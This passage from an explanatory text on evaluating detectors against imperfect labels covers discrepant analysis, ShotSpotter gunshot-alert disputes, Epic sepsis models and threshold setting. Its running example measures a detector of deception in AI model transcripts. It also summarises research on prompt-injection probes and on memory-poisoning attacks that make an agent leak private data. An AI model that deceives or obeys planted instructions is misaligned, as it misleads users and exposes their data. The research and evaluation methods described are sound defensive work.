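In the 10,000 transcripts, where the target is deception and the label records a false statement, the detector and the label disagree on 180. The detector flagged 95 transcripts without the label, and the reviewer finds that 5 of these are deceptive. It left 85 labeled transcripts unflagged, of which the reviewer finds that 15 are deceptive. The company corrects the label in these 180 cases and assumes that it was right in the rest. It now counts 415 + 5 = 420 correct alerts and 15 misses, which gives a recall of 420/435 and a precision of 420/510:

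| Rate | By the original label | After reviewing disagreements | By the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 83% | 97% | 70% |
| Precision | 81% | 82% | 27% |
| False positive rate | 1.0% | 0.9% | 3.8% |

The detector and the label agree on the 325 inherited errors (280 flagged honest mistakes and 45 missed omissions), so the reviewer never sees them and the method counts them as correct. The company would conclude that the detector was right on 9,895 transcripts, when the true number is 9,570. With a perfect reviewer, the overstatement always equals the number of inherited errors. A detector that had learned the label perfectly would never disagree with it, so the reviewer would have nothing to check and the detector would score 100%, even though only 30% of its alerts would be correct when judged against the target.

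The FDA, the American regulator of medical tests, points out in its guidance that even flipping a coin to settle the disagreements would raise the apparent agreement, because a review can turn a disagreement into an agreement but not the reverse. In this example, a coin would settle about 90 of the 180 disagreements in the detector's favour, while the perfect reviewer settles only 75 that way, so the coin would give the detector a higher score.

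### Discrepant analysis in medicine

Medical researchers call this method discrepant analysis or discrepant resolution. They used it widely in the 1990s to evaluate tests for chlamydia DNA. *Evaluation of bias in diagnostic-test sensitivity and specificity estimates (1998)* explains that if a new test is more sensitive than the established one, which for chlamydia was cell culture, many of its apparent false positives will be real infections that the older test missed. Researchers therefore retested those samples and recalculated the new test's accuracy.

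Hadgu was an early critic of discrepant analysis, in *The Discrepancy in Discrepant Analysis* (1996). In *Discrepant Analysis Is an Inappropriate and Unscientific Method* (2000), Hadgu endorsed a hypothetical example by McAdam in which the method greatly increased the estimates of a test's accuracy. Some researchers had defended the method by arguing that it estimated specificity with little bias, usually less than a comparison with culture did. Hadgu disputed this in *Discrepant analysis* (2001).

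The FDA's guidance includes an example with 220 people, of whom 51 are ill. From its figures we can calculate how well the method works for each rate:

| Rate | New test against older test | After reviewing disagreements | True figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 90.9% | 97.8% | 86.3% |
| Specificity | 97.2% | 100% | 99.4% |

In the FDA's example, the defenders' claim about specificity holds, since 100% is closer to the truth than 97.2%. But the estimate of sensitivity gets worse, because both tests missed 6 of the ill people and nobody retested them. The specificity claim fails for the 10,000 transcripts, where the review moves the false positive rate further from the truth. The FDA's two tests wrongly agree that a healthy person is ill only once, whereas the deception detector and its label wrongly agree that an honest transcript is deceptive 280 times. The defence is therefore weakest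 for detectors that have learned to flag the same negatives that the label mistakes for positives.

The FDA knows of no valid way to estimate sensitivity and specificity by resolving only the disagreements, a practice called discrepant analysis. It advises researchers to publish the original table and, if the reference is imperfect, to call the results "positive percent agreement" and "negative percent agreement". By this rule, the company should describe the detector's 83% recall against the label as positive percent agreement. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a systematic review, reports that researchers typically advise against discrepant analysis.

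Some studies still recalculate their results. *Multicenter evaluation of the multiplex polymerase chain reaction QIAstat-Dx Meningitis/Encephalitis Panel* describes further testing of 62 disagreements, of which 34 remained unresolved, and then reports that positive percent agreement "improved to 95.3%". *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel* takes a better approach, reporting what an investigation of the disagreements found but leaving the performance figures unchanged.

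Reviewing disagreements still helps developers compare the detector with the label. In the transcripts, the perfect reviewer sides with the label 105 times and with the detector 75 times, so the label is slightly more accurate overall. Developers can also learn from individual cases, such as the 5 alerts on deception by omission, which would show them that the label leaves out part of the target.

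### A procedure for ruling on alerts

A company that wants defensible error rates can settle most disputes in advance by following five steps:

1. **Fix the rules before looking at the detector's results.** The rules should define each verdict and say how much evidence it requires. The FDA advises setting a new reference standard independently of the new test's results, ideally before collecting any samples. If a dispute later exposes a gap in the rules, the company should amend them and rule again on every similar case, including those that nobody disputed.

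2. **Hide the detector's verdict and the proxy label from reviewers.** Reviewers should receive flagged and unflagged cases in one mixed queue, with the same background documents for each. Security analysts can't do this in their daily work, because the alert is what starts the investigation, so the company needs a separate sample for measuring error rates.

3. **Review a random sample of agreements as well as the disagreements.** The detector and the label are both positive for 415 of the transcripts. If reviewers check 100 of these, they will find that about 67 are not deceptive. Together with the 95 reviewed alerts that lacked the label, this puts precision at about 27%, plus or minus 7 percentage points. Estimating recall takes a much larger sample of the 9,405 transcripts on which both are negative, weighted by the sampling rate.

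4. **Record what happened and why the reviewer reached the verdict.** As with the kitchen log, an entry such as "authorised backup, confirmed by the manager" lets each party calculate its own rate.

5. **Keep "undetermined" as a verdict, and report the rates with those cases counted each way.** The FDA recommends a similar approach when a medical test gives an unclear result, since leaving such results out will probably bias the estimates.

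Undetermined cases can have a large effect on precision. Suppose reviewers check all 510 alerts and find that 120 are deceptive, 350 are not, and 40 are undetermined. Precision is 24% if none of the undetermined cases are deceptive and 31% if all of them are. Leaving them out gives 26%, which hides the uncertainty.

Recall is even less certain. Suppose the reviewers also check 949 of the 9,490 unflagged transcripts, and find 5 deceptive and 10 undetermined. Each checked transcript represents ten, so the detector has an estimated 50 misses and another 100 undetermined cases. If every undetermined case is deceptive, recall is 160/310, or 52%. If none are, it is 120/170, or 71%.

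The full range is wider, because the share of undetermined cases that are deceptive may differ between flagged and unflagged transcripts. If all the undetermined unflagged transcripts are deceptive and none of the undetermined flagged ones are, recall is 120/270, or 44%. In the reverse case, it is 160/210, or 76%. A company that must show a recall of at least 60% could not do so from these reviews, even before allowing for sampling error. It would need more evidence about the undetermined cases, starting with the unflagged ones, which account for most of the range.

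## A dispute worked through: gunshot alerts in New York and Chicago

ShotSpotter listens for gunfire through sensors placed around a city and alerts the police. SoundThinking (2026), the company that runs it, counted 200,876 published alerts in 2025. The company claims a false positive rate of 0.5% or less, while some critics put it above 80%. *Roanoke Removes Gunshot Detectors Months After Approving Them* (Tuccille, 2026) quotes the higher figure from a report by Jonathan Hofer of the Independent Institute, a think tank. Both figures appear to be false alert shares, so the two sides disagree about which alerts are false rather than about the denominator, which was the issue in the facial recognition dispute.

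### From a loud sound to an alert

ShotSpotter's sensors pick up loud, sudden sounds. Software estimates where each sound came from by comparing the times and angles at which it reached several sensors. The software also filters out sounds that are clearly not gunfire. An employee then listens to the recording, looks at the shape of the sound wave, and either publishes the sound as gunfire or dismisses it. The company aims to do this within 60 seconds. Officers who respond to a published alert look for victims, witnesses and shell casings.

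The detector is therefore software and a person working together, and the employee's willingness to publish doubtful sounds acts as a threshold. Fireworks are the typical look-alike negative. Whether an alert is correct depends on which of three targets people have in mind:

| Target | Firework that sounds like a gun | Shot that leaves no trace | Shot that leaves shell casings |
|---|---|---|---|
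| The sound of a gunshot | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| A shot fired | False | Correct | Correct |
| A shooting the police can confirm | False | False | Correct |

SoundThinking and its critics mostly claim to be talking about the second target. But nobody can directly observe whether someone fired a shot, so each side uses a different reference label.

### New York's 940 alerts

The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department's Oversight* examined what officers found when they responded to alerts. In June 2023 they responded to 940. They confirmed 122 as shootings and ruled 47 unfounded, for example because the noise came from firecrackers. They could not confirm the other 771. The false alert share depends almost entirely on how we treat those 771:

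| Unconfirmed alerts | Calculation | False alert share |
|---|---|---|
| Count as correct | 47/940 | 5% |
| Leave out | 47/169 | 28% |
| Count as errors | 818/940 | 87% |

The 28% figure assumes that the unconfirmed alerts contain the same mix of shots and false alarms as the resolved ones. This would be true if officers could resolve real shots and false alarms equally often, about 18% of the time. There is no particular reason to expect this, since shell casings and firecracker remains are not equally easy to find, and finding neither does not show whether a shot was fired.

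The auditors reported that 13% of alerts led to confirmed shootings and that officers spent 427 hours investigating the other 818, which the auditors did not call false. Those investigations took up police time whether or not someone had fired a gun. In the other months the auditors examined, the confirmed share ranged from 8% to 20%. They chose the months by judgement, and picked July 2022 because ShotSpotter's contractual performance was lowest then, so they warn against projecting the results to other periods.

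### Why a shot may leave no trace

The police department and SoundThinking both objected to using confirmed shootings as the measure. In a letter to the Comptroller, SoundThinking (2024) pointed out that revolvers don't eject casings, casings from a shot fired inside a car may stay there, and some shooters pick theirs up. Wounded people may leave, and witnesses may refuse to talk. Many alerts come at night, when officers have little access to private security cameras.

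The department added that detectives follow up on the overwhelming majority of alerts and may confirm some shootings later. It does not record these later confirmations against the original alerts, so the figures leave them out. The auditors replied that it should start recording them. The department said it was open to a better standard but that the auditors had not proposed one.

These are good reasons not to count all 771 alerts as errors, but they don't tell us how many of them were shots. That depends on how often officers can confirm a real shot. If they confirm half of them, for example, the 122 confirmed alerts imply about 244 real shots:

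| Share of real shots that officers confirm | Alerts caused by real shots | False alert share |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 122 | 87% |
| 50% | 244 | 74% |
| 25% | 488 | 48% |
| 14% | 893 | 5% |

Officers would have to miss the evidence of about six in every seven shots for the false alert share to be as low as 5%. This is possible, but neither the department nor SoundThinking has measured how often officers miss such evidence. The company attached recordings of five unconfirmed alerts to its letter and argued that even an untrained listener could recognise the gunshots. The five may well be real, but the company chose them, so they are weak evidence about the other unconfirmed alerts.

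SoundThinking also argues that the lack of a 911 call (the American emergency number) proves little, because 75% to 80% of shootings in New York go unreported. Its auditors cite a similar figure of 88% from a Brookings Institution study of Washington, DC. That study used ShotSpotter data to count the gunfire, so any false alerts would make people seem less likely to report shots than they are. Among the 122 confirmed shootings in New York, only 33 (27%) had no 911 call. But this figure is probably too low for shots in general, because a 911 call is one way an alert can be "confirmed".

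Some of the 122 could also be wrong, because the audit counts calls as confirmation and a firework can prompt both an alert and a call from a neighbour. The audit does not separate the alerts confirmed only by a call, so even the 87% is not a strict upper limit.

### How the vendor's audit reaches 0.36%

*Independent Audit of the ShotSpotter Accuracy, 2019-2022* (Edgeworth Economics, 2023), which SoundThinking commissioned, puts the false positive rate at 0.36% in 2022. If this is a share of the 270,367 alerts published that year, that is about 970 false alerts. An alert counts as false only if a client reports a possible error and SoundThinking's own review confirms it. All other alerts count as correct, including those for which officers found nothing.

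In New York, this rule would count the 771 unconfirmed alerts as correct, since officers who find no evidence usually can't say that nobody fired a gun. Even so, the 47 unfounded alerts were 5% of the total, about 14 times Edgeworth's rate. The two figures cover different years and places, so New York may have had more false alerts than other cities. The difference could also arise because police departments don't report every unfounded alert to the company, or because the company rejects some of the reports.

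Edgeworth recognised that clients who rarely report errors could make the system look too accurate. To check this, Edgeworth removed the clients with the lowest reporting rates, and in a separate test raised their rates to that of the client at the 10th percentile, counting every additional report as an error. Overall accuracy fell by less than 1% each time. However, raising the rates is a small adjustment, because about 90% of clients already report errors more often than the client at the 10th percentile. These tests can show whether a few clients with unusually low reporting rates distort the average, but they can't detect errors that nearly all clients fail to report because their officers can't recognise them.

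Edgeworth checked SoundThinking's records and arithmetic, but did not investigate a sample of alerts to see whether gunshots had caused them. The 0.36% is therefore best understood as the share of alerts that clients disputed successfully. If the company's reviewers were right about the alerts they accepted as errors, at least 0.36% of alerts were false.

SoundThinking's *Why the Chicago OIG Report is Misunderstood* defines a false positive as an alert sent when there was no gunfire. This definition is clear and based on the target. But the same page describes an alert as digital evidence that gunfire occurred. The recording is useful evidence, especially if an independent expert listens to it. If the alert itself is treated as proof of gunfire, though, the detector's output becomes its own reference label, and no alert can be counted as false.

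### The contract formula

New York's contract requires ShotSpotter to detect 90% of outdoor, unsuppressed gunfire in the coverage areas, for standard ammunition above .25 calibre, and to locate it within 25 metres. To decide whether the company has met this target, the city uses the formula

performance rate = published alerts / (published alerts + missed incidents + false negatives)

The contract calls a shooting a "missed incident" if the system did not detect it, and a "false negative" if the system detected it but the software or a reviewer dismissed it. Both are false negatives in the ordinary sense, so the formula resembles recall, except that it uses all published alerts instead of only true positives.

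In January 2022, shortly before the target took effect, Manhattan had 102 published alerts, 18 missed incidents and 2 false negatives. The rate was 102/122, or 84%. If ShotSpotter had sent another 100 alerts that month, all set off by fireworks, the rate would have been 202/222, or 91%, and the company would have met the target with a worse detector.

The formula also applies different standards of proof to alerts and misses. A miss counts only if the police confirm a shooting, usually after a 911 call or a report from a patrol, while an alert needs no confirmation. Suppose that officers confirmed 20% of Manhattan's alerts that month, the highest share the auditors found in any month they examined. Requiring confirmation for both would give about 20 detected shootings and 20 undetected ones, a recall of 50%:

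| Manhattan, January 2022 | Alerts counted | Misses of both kinds | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract formula | 102 | 20 | 84% |
| With 100 added false alerts | 202 | 20 | 91% |
| Confirmed alerts only, if 20% are confirmed | 20 | 20 | 50% |

The 20% is a citywide figure from a later month, so the last row is only an illustration. It would also understate recall for all shots if 911 callers mostly report the kinds of shooting that leave evidence and ShotSpotter detects other kinds more easily.

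The Wilson Center for Science and Justice's *Evaluation of Durham's ShotSpotter Installation* provides a more direct check on misses. It reports that the system in Durham, North Carolina, sent alerts for 26 of 52 serious incidents, while people called 911 about 50 of them. Comparing this 50% recall with the 90% target is unfair to the company if some of the shots were indoors or otherwise outside the contract's terms.

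SoundThinking says it has paid New York about $90,756 in penalties for missing the target between 2022 and mid-2024. The formula imposes no penalty for false alerts, so a reviewer who is unsure about a sound has a financial reason to publish it. The auditors did not accuse the company of doing this, but they recommended that the department adopt a standard that accounts for unconfirmed alerts.

### Changing the denominator in Chicago

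*The Chicago Police Department's Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (Chicago Office of Inspector General, 2021) analysed 50,176 alerts from January 2020 to May 2021. The report calls all of these "confirmed", meaning only that ShotSpotter's reviewers had classified the sounds as probable gunshots, whereas in New York "confirmed" means that the police found evidence.

The records give an outcome for 41,830 of the alerts, and 4,556 of these outcomes indicate a gun-related crime. That is 10.9% of the alerts with a recorded outcome, or 9.1% of all alerts if we assume officers found nothing in the 8,346 cases without one. If all of those cases had led to evidence of a gun crime, the share of all alerts would be 26%, so the missing records could change the result by much more than the gap between 9.1% and 10.9% suggests.

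Many of the missing outcomes may belong to duplicate records. Chicago's database had 8,379 ShotSpotter events tagged as duplicates, and the Inspector General kept those whose final classification was a ShotSpotter alert. That number is so close to the 8,346 missing outcomes that these may be largely the same records, with the outcome entered only once for each incident. In that case, 10.9% would be the better estimate.

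The numerator has a different problem because it counts gun crimes rather than shots. The 4,556 cases include 239 of unlawful handgun possession. If officers respond to a firework and find someone carrying an illegal gun, the alert counts towards the total even though nobody fired. But the total leaves out 766 cases of criminal damage to vehicles or property, some of which may have involved bullets.

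Chicago's Office of Inspector General did not treat the remaining 90% of alerts as false, although critics sometimes do. In its *OIG Finds That ShotSpotter Alerts Rarely Lead to Evidence* (2021), Deborah Witzburg, then the deputy inspector general for public safety, said the study was "not about technological accuracy, it's about operational value". SoundThinking is right to object when people present the 90% as a false positive rate. The finding is still relevant to a city deciding whether to send officers to 50,000 alerts, since about nine in ten produced no recorded evidence of a gun crime.

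### Evaluations from 2025 and 2026

More recent evaluations have not settled how many alerts are false. *Evaluation of Fayetteville's ShotSpotter Installation* (Gettleman and Kendall, 2025) covered the first 18 months of ShotSpotter in Fayetteville, North Carolina. The police kept a "Ground Truth" workbook with 975 alert records, including whether officers found casings, damage, victims or witnesses, but it had no field for whether officers had confirmed gunfire. The evaluators could approximate confirmation from the other fields, but could not tell false alerts from real shots for which officers found no evidence, so they declined to assess the system's accuracy. They also lacked outcomes for incidents that people had reported only by calling 911, which would have shown how often officers find evidence when the report comes from a person.

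In Detroit, researchers examined 5,853 alerts up to November 2022. Homeland Security News Wire's *Detroit Is Spending Millions on Gunshot Detection Tech* (2026) reports that officers recovered at least one firearm after 798 of those alerts (13.6%) and made an arrest after two. The study was still under peer review at the time. Neither figure measures accuracy, because a shooter can escape with the gun. Arrest counts also depend on how people link arrests to alerts. The city's police chief has credited ShotSpotter with both 78 and 256 arrests in 2025.

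Michigan Public's *Detroit takes aim at ShotSpotter* (2026) adds that the study found the system deterred people from reporting gunshots. The Chicago report cites similar research from St. Louis, where 911 calls about shots fell by about 30% after the sensors went in. New York counts such calls as confirmation, so if residents stop calling because they expect the sensors to report the shots, the confirmed share of alerts will fall even if the detector is as accurate as before.

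### What a live-fire test would add

In a controlled test, the police would safely fire guns at known times and places in the coverage area, and set off fireworks at others. This would provide the reference labels that the street data lack. The test could also check the contract's actual terms, including the calibre and the 25 metres. SoundThinking's reviewers should not know when the test takes place, since they might listen more carefully or publish doubtful sounds more readily.

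The test would have to be fairly large. If the system detected 90 of 100 shots, the 95% interval for its recall would be about 82% to 95%, too wide to show whether it met the 90% target. The shots should also cover different weapons, streets and levels of background noise. SoundThinking has blamed missed shots in Manhattan partly on noise and dense buildings, so a test in a quiet park would be weak evidence of the system's recall in Harlem.

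The share of ordinary alerts that are false depends on the base rate as well as the detector's accuracy, so even a perfect test of the detector could not determine it alone. Suppose the test shows that ShotSpotter sends alerts for 90% of shots and 10% of fireworks. In a month with 1,000 shots and 500 fireworks, it would send 900 correct alerts and 50 false ones, so about 5% of its alerts would be false. In a month with 100 shots and 5,000 fireworks, it would send 90 correct alerts and 500 false ones, so about 85% would be false. The same detector could therefore produce a figure close to either side's claim.

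To find the share on real streets, a city would need to investigate a random sample of alerts more thoroughly, for example by collecting private video the next day and having independent experts listen to the recordings. Some alerts would remain undetermined, but each one resolved would narrow the range between 5% and 87%. New York could start with little extra work by recording what its detectives find when they follow up on alerts.

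## Choosing the negatives, the unit of counting and the threshold

A month with more fireworks makes more of ShotSpotter's alerts false, even if the detector stays the same. The false positive rate doesn't depend on how common the target is, so people often treat it as a fixed property of the detector. But it does depend on which negatives the evaluators include. The deception detector in the 10,000-transcript example has three false positive rates, all measured against the target:

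| Negatives | Flagged | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| No deception and no false statement | 90 of 9,450 | 0.95% |
| Honest mistakes (look-alike negatives) | 280 of 350 | 80% |
| All transcripts without deception | 370 of 9,800 | 3.8% |

### Which negatives to report

The company should use the 3.8% to plan its own reviews, because that figure reflects its actual mix of transcripts. The 80% shows whether the detector can tell deception from an honest mistake, so it matters most to a team whose model has made one. The 0.95% shows how often the detector flags ordinary traffic. It would suit a product where honest mistakes almost never occur, but on its own it would mislead nearly everyone else.

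Publishing the 0.95% and the 80% separately lets other organisations estimate their own false positive rates. If honest mistakes make up 20% of another company's non-deceptive transcripts, its rate would be about 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 0.95% = 17%, assuming its honest mistakes resemble the first company's.

Real detectors can show gaps as large as this one. In *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, Kale and Vishwanath (2026) tested probes that look for instructions an attacker has planted in the material an AI agent reads. The probes had an AUROC close to 1 on the negatives developers usually use, which come from other moments in the same attacked conversations. Kale and Vishwanath then tried harder negatives, from the same moment of the same task as the attack. At the default threshold, the typical probe flagged 80% of "clean twins", which lacked the planted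 text, and 98% of harmless notices formatted like the attack. It also flagged 90% of harmless instructions to human readers, such as a request to bring a laptop to a workshop.

Adding clean twins and harmless notices to the training data cut the first two rates to 17% and 11%. The old and new probes both scored close to 1 on the usual negatives, so a developer who tested only on those would have seen no improvement.

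Negatives can also come from the wrong setting. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) describes a detector for attacks in which someone plants text in an agent's stored notes to make the agent send out private data. Its developers first measured the false positive rate on attacked sessions in which no data leaked. On ordinary sessions, the detector flagged every case in which the agent looked something up in its notes and then sent a message, such as emailing a deadline to its team. Some language models habitually do this, so the false positive rate depended on which model the agent used.

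Kramár and colleagues test their cyberattack probes on several sets of negatives, reporting separate false positive rates for ordinary traffic, harmless prompts that are hard to classify, conversations with several turns, and long inputs. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) uses artificial security logs in which every harmless event that resembles an attack is labeled with its cause, such as staff responding to an incident, so analysts can trace each false positive to a particular kind of legitimate work.

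### Messages and conversations

An error rate also depends on the unit of counting. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages, and one flag sends the whole conversation for review. If its errors are independent, the chance that it flags nothing in a harmless conversation of 50 messages is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%, so it sends about 39% of such conversations for review. Keeping that figure to 1% would require a rate of about 0.02% per message.

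Errors are rarely independent, because messages in a conversation share a topic and a style. If the detector falsely flags 1% of messages, the share of conversations sent to review could be anywhere from 1%, if it flags every message in the affected conversations, to 50%, if no conversation contains more than one false alert. The company therefore has to measure the rate on whole conversations. Correlation usually means fewer flagged conversations, but the detector may flag the same people repeatedly, such as a teacher of computer security.

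Counting by conversation can also inflate recall. Suppose a conversation of 50 messages contains one deceptive message, which the detector misses. If the detector wrongly flags about 1% of honest messages and its errors are independent, there is a 39% chance that it flags at least one of the other 49, and the conversation then counts as a true positive. A detector that never recognised deception would therefore appear to have a recall of 39%. To prevent this, reviewers can count a true positive only when the detector flags the deceptive message itself.

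Repeated alerts on one event cause a similar problem. Suppose a model keeps up one deception for ten messages and tells four other lies of one message each. The detector flags six of the ten messages and misses all four of the other lies. Recall is 43% by message (6 of 14) but 20% by event (1 of 5). Recall by event is better for judging how many deceptions would go undetected, because a long deception needs to be caught only once. For precision, the company should group alerts by a rule fixed in advance, such as counting one per conversation per hour, and apply it to both true and false alerts. If it grouped only the false ones, precision would look better than it is.

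### Sepsis alerts and the doctor's own suspicion

An alert can be correct but too late to be useful. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment improves survival. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells record-keeping software to hospitals, released a model that scores patients' risk of sepsis several times an hour. Its inputs included antibiotic orders, which doctors often place because they already suspect an infection.

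In 2021 Andrew Wong and other researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of the model on 38,455 hospital stays. The AUROC was 0.63. At a threshold of 6 on a scale of 0 to 100, the model raised alerts in 6,971 stays and caught 843 of 2,552 cases of sepsis, a recall of 33% and a precision of 12%. Of those 843 patients, only 183 had not received timely antibiotics. If the target is sepsis that doctors are failing to treat promptly, about one flagged stay in 38 was a true positive.

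*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* gives Epic's reported AUROC for its sepsis model as 0.76 to 0.83, but pooled three outside studies and got 0.65. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the 2021 researchers said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used a different definition of sepsis, based on billing codes, that he considered imprecise.

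Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, asked how much of the model's success came after doctors had begun to act. They used 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan, 4.9% of them with sepsis. As signs of suspicion, they took orders for antibiotics, fluids, blood cultures or a lactate test, which doctors use to check for sepsis. In 85% of the sepsis cases, at least one of these orders came before the patient met the formal criteria. The researchers took each patient's highest score up to three different cut-off points:

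| Scores included | AUROC | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Also before any sign of suspicion | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In the last row, precision is about the same as the base rate, so a patient with an alert was about as likely to be a true case as a patient picked at random.

An alert can count as a success even when it only reflects the doctor's judgement. For example, a doctor might suspect sepsis at 2:00 and order antibiotics. The order enters the patient's record, the score crosses the threshold at 2:20, and the patient meets the formal criteria at 3:00. An evaluator who compares the alert with the 3:00 label will record a correct warning 40 minutes early. But if the target is sepsis that nobody has noticed, the alert is a false positive, and the model's failure to alert before 2:00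 was a false negative.

Echoes explain only part of the fall from 0.62 to 0.47, because earlier predictions also have less information to work with. The typical sepsis patient had 22 laboratory and medication orders on record at the first sign of suspicion and 79 on meeting the criteria. The researchers therefore built a simpler model that ignored doctors' orders, and its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. The Epic model's larger fall suggests that it relied on doctors' orders, but the comparison can't show exactly how much. Epic's spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review (*Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*) that other organisations had published evidence that the model benefits patients. The model could do so even if it only repeats doctors' suspicions, for example if its alerts speed up the rest of the team.

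### The revised sepsis model

These results describe the original model. In 2022, Epic released a different one that hospitals can train on their own records. By August 2025, Epic said that 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new model, while more than 100 organisations still used the original.

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, compared the two on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 for the new model and from 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. When the researchers excluded scores from after the first sign that doctors suspected sepsis, the new model's range fell only slightly, to 0.80 to 0.90. This is good evidence that the new model does more than detect doctors' existing suspicions. At a recall of 60%, its precision was 13% to 26%, so most of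 its alerts were still false.

The reference label was Sepsis-3, a widely used definition that, in this study, required orders for a culture and antibiotics. A patient with sepsis who never received those orders therefore can't count as a false negative. And if an alert persuades a doctor to place the orders, it helps create the label that counts the alert as correct. The researchers recognised this risk, but found that recorded sepsis rates had not changed after the new model was introduced.

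Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, avoided the feedback by hiding the scores from doctors. Across 198,494 visits, the AUROC was 0.89 by Sepsis-3 and between 0.85 and 0.94 by two other official definitions. Excluding scores generated after the first order for blood cultures or antibiotics made little difference. Excluding scores generated after the first lactate order reduced the Sepsis-3 AUROC to 0.75, though a measure of precision rose. One explanation is that this analysis left out patients who never had a lactate test, who are mostly easy negatives.

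Easy negatives raise the overall AUROC. In about two thirds of the visits, the patient went home from the emergency department, and few of these patients had sepsis. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUROC was 0.75. Very ill patients without sepsis can look much like patients who have it. Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a similar pattern for the original model, which performed worse at hospitals with sicker patients.

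The unit of counting also matters. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) evaluated the new model in two ways on the same 31,951 hospital stays. The patient-level evaluation used the model's highest score in the eight hours before sepsis, or in the whole stay for patients without sepsis. The prediction-level evaluation checked, for every hour, whether sepsis followed within eight hours.

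| Unit | AUROC | Precision | False alerts per true alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | 0.86 | 14.5% | 6 |
| Prediction | 0.62 | 4% | 24 |

Counting by patient leaves out false alerts that came long before a patient developed sepsis. It also makes the detector look better because patients without sepsis typically stay less than five hours, which leaves little time for a false alert. Counting by prediction is closer to the experience of a nurse who has to respond to every alert.

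The 0.62 is much lower than the 0.84 that Dutta and colleagues found for predictions over the same eight hours. One possible reason is that Tuttle and colleagues tested the model without local training. Another is that they compared patients who had been in hospital for the same length of time, then averaged the results. Pooling all the hours is an easier test, because most sepsis began soon after arrival, when scores were also high.

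Hospitals often mute further alerts for some hours after one sounds. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated muting for eight hours, the AUROC fell to 0.53, probably because early false alerts muted later alerts closer to the onset of sepsis. An evaluation should therefore score the alerts that staff would see.

An alert may be late even if it comes before the labelled onset of sepsis. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read descriptions of eight real cases and recommended starting antibiotics an average of 7.0 hours before the Sepsis-3 onset. For a patient with that average gap, an alert three hours before onset would count as early under the label, even though it came four hours after the clinicians' recommended treatment time.

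### When one case in 10,000 is positive

Sepsis is fairly common in hospitals, but many targets are much rarer. Suppose a detector with 95% recall and a 1% false positive rate examines a million cases, of which 1 in 10,000 is positive. It finds 95 of the 100 positives and flags 9,999 of the 999,900 negatives, so its precision is 95/10,094, or about 0.9%.

The same result comes from multiplying odds. If *b* is the base rate, then

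true alerts / false alerts = [*b* / (1 − *b*)] × [recall / false positive rate]

The odds start at 1 to 9,999, and an alert multiplies them by 95, which gives about 1 to 105. Raising recall to 100% would barely help. For half the alerts to be correct, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.0095%. To be 95% confident that a detector meets this standard, a developer would need to test it on about 32,000 representative negatives, even with no false alerts.

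Running a second detector on every alert can raise precision. If it has the same error rates as the first and its errors are independent of the first one's, about 90 true alerts and 100 false ones remain, a precision of 47%. But both detectors tend to flag the same look-alike negatives. If the second removes only 90% of the false alerts, about 1,000 remain and precision is 8%.

### Setting the threshold from costs

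Low precision is acceptable if reviews are cheap and misses are expensive. In the example of a million cases, reviewers examine about 106 alerts for each positive they find. At $10 per review, each positive costs about $1,060 to find, which is worthwhile if missing it would cause $100,000 of harm.

In general, an alert is worth raising if the probability that the target is present is greater than the cost of a review divided by the harm that catching the target prevents. If a review costs $10 and catching a deception prevents $30 of harm, the threshold should be one third. This works only if the detector's scores are accurate probabilities, and many detectors' scores aren't. Dutta and colleagues point out that a score of 60 from the sepsis model does not mean a 60% risk. A developer can instead try several thresholds on a labeled sample that reflects real use and choose the one with the lowest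 total cost of reviews and misses.

Kramár and colleagues chose their threshold by minimising a weighted sum of false positive and false negative rates, with the most weight on false alerts in ordinary traffic. This can be reasonable even if missed attacks do much more harm than false alerts, because the weights should reflect how common each kind of case is as well as how harmful each error is. If one request in 10,000 is an attack, and a miss does 1,000 times as much harm as a false alert, the false positive rate should still get about ten times the weight of the false negative rate. However, the data they used to choose the threshold included no hard negatives (harmless prompts that resemble attacks), so the choice did not account for false alerts on them.

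Giving the two rates equal weight also implies a judgement about how bad a miss is compared with a false alert. In Dutta and colleagues' data, where 2.9% of visits involved sepsis, it would mean counting one miss as equal to about 33 false alerts. Their threshold for balancing recall against specificity flagged 21% of all visits, with a recall of 82% and a precision of 11%. They found the model worth using only if false alerts were much less serious than misses.

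Staff time may set a stricter limit. *Prospective evaluation of an automated method to identify patients with severe sepsis* describes a hospital where an earlier alert had produced so many false positives that clinicians stopped paying attention to it. To avoid this with the replacement, the hospital's team chose a threshold that gave a recall of 76% instead of the planned 80%.

### Thresholds tuned on the proxy label

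A threshold chosen to suit the label may be wrong for the target. In the 10,000-transcript example, 415 of the 510 alerts are correct by the label. If each review costs $10 and each correct alert saves $30, the company would expect to gain $12,450 − $5,100 = $7,350. But only 140 of the alerts catch deception, so the company saves $4,200, which is $900 less than it spends on reviews.

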